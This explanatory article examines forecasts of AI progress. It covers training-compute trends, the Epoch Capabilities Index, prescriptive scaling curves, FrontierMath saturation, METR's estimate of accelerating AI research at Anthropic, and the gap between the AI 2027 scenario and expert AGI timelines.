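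Developers also can't follow the new trend for long. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that they can increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and every further increase would then take about as much compute as enlarging the whole training run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there seem to be no reliable public estimates of the compute behind it or the other closed frontier models of 2026. Without them, outsiders can't check the prediction or plot these models' performance against compute.

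Even with full access, anyone estimating a model's training compute would have to decide what to count. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training runs, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 if experiments are included. A large model can also generate training text for a smaller one, and it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

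Better methods loosen the link between compute and capability further, at a rate that is hard to pin down. Ho and colleagues estimate it with the formula

C = k·ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k sets how much extra compute helps, and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since models in a family share a training method, and then measured how fast b rose among the best models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of about 6.

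Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4 a year, the Llama 3.1 models imply 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that methods haven't improved and all progress depends on compute, while a factor of 50 would mean that capability would keep rising quickly even if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that better methods help equally at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

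Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of new capacity would double each year, which can't go on indefinitely.

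### What a given budget can achieve

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after the usual post-training, rather than the score of a typical model. It aims to make forecasts from compute that stay accurate as post-training changes. It uses about 5,000 existing sets of results and over 2,000 new ones, for models whose weights anyone can download.

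For each of six benchmarks, the study fits an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. The best score would be less reliable because a single outlier could determine it. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give scores of 83% for following precise instructions, 54% for hard mathematics problems (MATH Level 5) and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

To test whether the curves hold for later models, the study divided the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. If a curve still applies, 98% of the new models should score below it. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the actual share stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

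This result is good but less impressive than it sounds, because when only 2% of models should score above the curve, an error of two percentage points can mean that 4% do. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On a measure that also counts how far scores lie from the curve, the S-shaped curve did about a fifth better than the flat line.

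Extrapolation failed most clearly in mathematics, where new models kept scoring above the old curve. The estimated attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Part of both rises may come from training small models on more text, which increases their compute. Models with only pretraining were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics. Compute therefore seems to predict scores best where most of the ability comes from pretraining, and worst where developers are still finding better ways to bring that ability out.

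The study then tested about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The older curves still marked the upper limit on most benchmarks, with mathematics again the main exception. That is useful to developers working with ordinary amounts of compute. But to avoid extrapolation, the study compared periods only at amounts of compute that appeared in both, so the results don't show what more compute than anyone has yet used would achieve.

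### The record of the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been a better guide to the frontier than compute, apart from one large increase in its growth rate. Epoch AI fits a straight line rising 6 points a year to the non-reasoning models that set records between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and another rising 14 points a year to the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which looked for a single break in the trend, found one in April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

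Ho and colleagues calculated that extending the trend in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The error is larger over longer periods. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to September 2026 gives a score of about 145, whereas GPT-6 Astra scores 169, a difference larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

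The steeper line has held up well so far. Epoch AI fitted it to records up to June 2026 and published a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time, so the two records since then are a test of its predictions.

| Model | Release | Predicted ECI | 90% range | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 165 | 162 to 171 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 168 | 164 to 174 | 174 |

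Both models scored above the central prediction, and Fable 5.2 is at the very top of the predicted range. This could be the start of another acceleration, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that it is one data point. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method shortly before, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, enough to put Fable 5.2 either inside or above the range.

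METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace is further evidence of an acceleration. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times when METR included recent unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) METR attributes most of the increase in pace to AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully assess this. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

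People can also easily see a sudden change of pace where there is none. Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in speed within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. They recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further.

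Even a real acceleration in the index might not be general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found faster progress on the ECI, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, all of which rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both, and programs can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it has too little early data to rule one out. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on.

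In the same study, several curves that bend upward predicted held-out results nearly as well as the pair of straight lines did, so past results do little to settle which forecast is right. One of these curves is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Extrapolating it implies drastic change within years, while extrapolating the straight lines implies another 14 points a year.

### When a benchmark runs out

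AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems written by specialists, to solving nearly all of it in 14 months. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the one problem no model had yet solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The second score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain a rise of over 90 points.

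The scores alone gave little reason in 2025 to expect this, because a benchmark barely registers improvement when scores are near zero. Ho and colleagues ranked Tier 4 among the hardest benchmarks they studied, but warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because most of the available scores came from models that could hardly do them. Now that Tier 4 is saturated, it also can't show whether a later model is better than Astra.

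Test developers therefore have to keep replacing their tests, and the replacements are getting harder to make. METR's latest update on capabilities, by Kinniment and colleagues, has this difficulty in its title. The ECI links old tests to new ones, but it can't always separate the leading models either. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

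Benchmark scores can also become misleading before any model reaches 100%, if the questions leak into training data. *Prescriptive Scaling* checked for leaks from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. It compared models released before and after the competition that had similar scores on an older test. The later models did slightly better on AIME than expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to explain much of the rise in mathematics scores, though they may have had a small effect.

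Tier 4 tested whether models could solve very difficult problems with definite answers. It didn't require them to decide which problems were worth solving. METR's newer tasks require some of that judgment, and models have done worse on them. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Models improved at mathematics much faster than the early scores suggested, but that doesn't show whether their judgment will improve as quickly.

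### Forecasts that came out too low or too high

Experts have often underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Some specialists in measuring AI also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year.

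The best-known forecast in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. Naam argues that systems in real use are falling further behind both the scenario and extrapolations of METR's time horizon. He relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies.

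OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures support Naam's view of agents' level of ability. In October, agents still failed slightly more than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, although METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of 12 hours for a model released in February. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

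The case for slow growth is weaker. In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at the March success rate had more than doubled in seven months. This can be consistent with Naam's finding, which covers June to October and concerns the length of task agents could complete 80% of the time. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers probably give agents harder work as they come to trust them.

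Thezvi reaches the opposite conclusion from Naam and puts AI progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He relies on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, whereas Naam compares the length of tasks that agents can finish. Progress can be ahead of the scenario on one measure and behind it on the other, because AI could speed up research a good deal by doing enough shorter tasks, even while failing at most day-long ones.

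### Why forecasters disagree by decades

The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have access to the same trend data but forecast different timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, and Naam says the project's leaders still expect extremely capable AI fairly soon. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050 and its median superforecaster by 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that is 80%. The typical expert therefore sees roughly a 40% chance of it by 2050.

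Different readings of the time horizon can't produce a gap this large on their own. If general intelligence required a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, and the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double seven times. If agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, it would have to double more times.

| Horizon on real work in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
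|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, as on the benchmark | 7 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| A tenth of that | 10.3 | Summer 2029 | Spring 2032 |
| A hundredth of that | 13.6 | Autumn 2030 | Early 2034 |

Even if benchmarks overstate capability a hundredfold and growth returns to its slower historical rate, the projected date moves by less than six years, because steady exponential growth makes up for large errors in the starting point fairly quickly.

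The dates depend much more on the assumption that every doubling takes equally long. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the top row's date moves from mid-2028 to the end of 2027, and the horizon grows past any finite length by the middle of 2029. If each doubling takes 20% more time than the last, the bottom row's date moves from 2030 to the mid-2040s. Current data fit either pattern about as well as they fit a constant doubling time.

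*AI 2027* assumes that AI systems that can do AI research will shorten the time to the next improvement. Thezvi reasons similarly when he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's estimate for Anthropic gives this view some support. Slower growth in the supply of compute counts against it, as does the possibility that research will increasingly depend on experiments that AI can't speed up. The 2050 forecast for general intelligence is a panel's median, so it combines many people's reasons and isn't based on a single model. But anyone who accepts the current trend and still gives a date that late must expect progress to slow considerably, or think that general intelligence requires something the time horizon doesn't measure.

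The panel's definition makes the latter more likely. It counts a system as generally intelligent only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level. If AI surpassed programmers in 2028 and accountants in 2030 but not diplomats or head teachers until 2050, the date would be 2050. *AI 2027* starts with programming and AI research, where horizons are longest and programs can check much of the work, and relies on automated researchers to close the remaining gaps quickly.

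How quickly they could do so depends on whether general capability is one ability or many. If it is many abilities, even very fast research may be delayed by the need for training data on each occupation. Diplomacy, for instance, produces few cases whose success anyone can measure.
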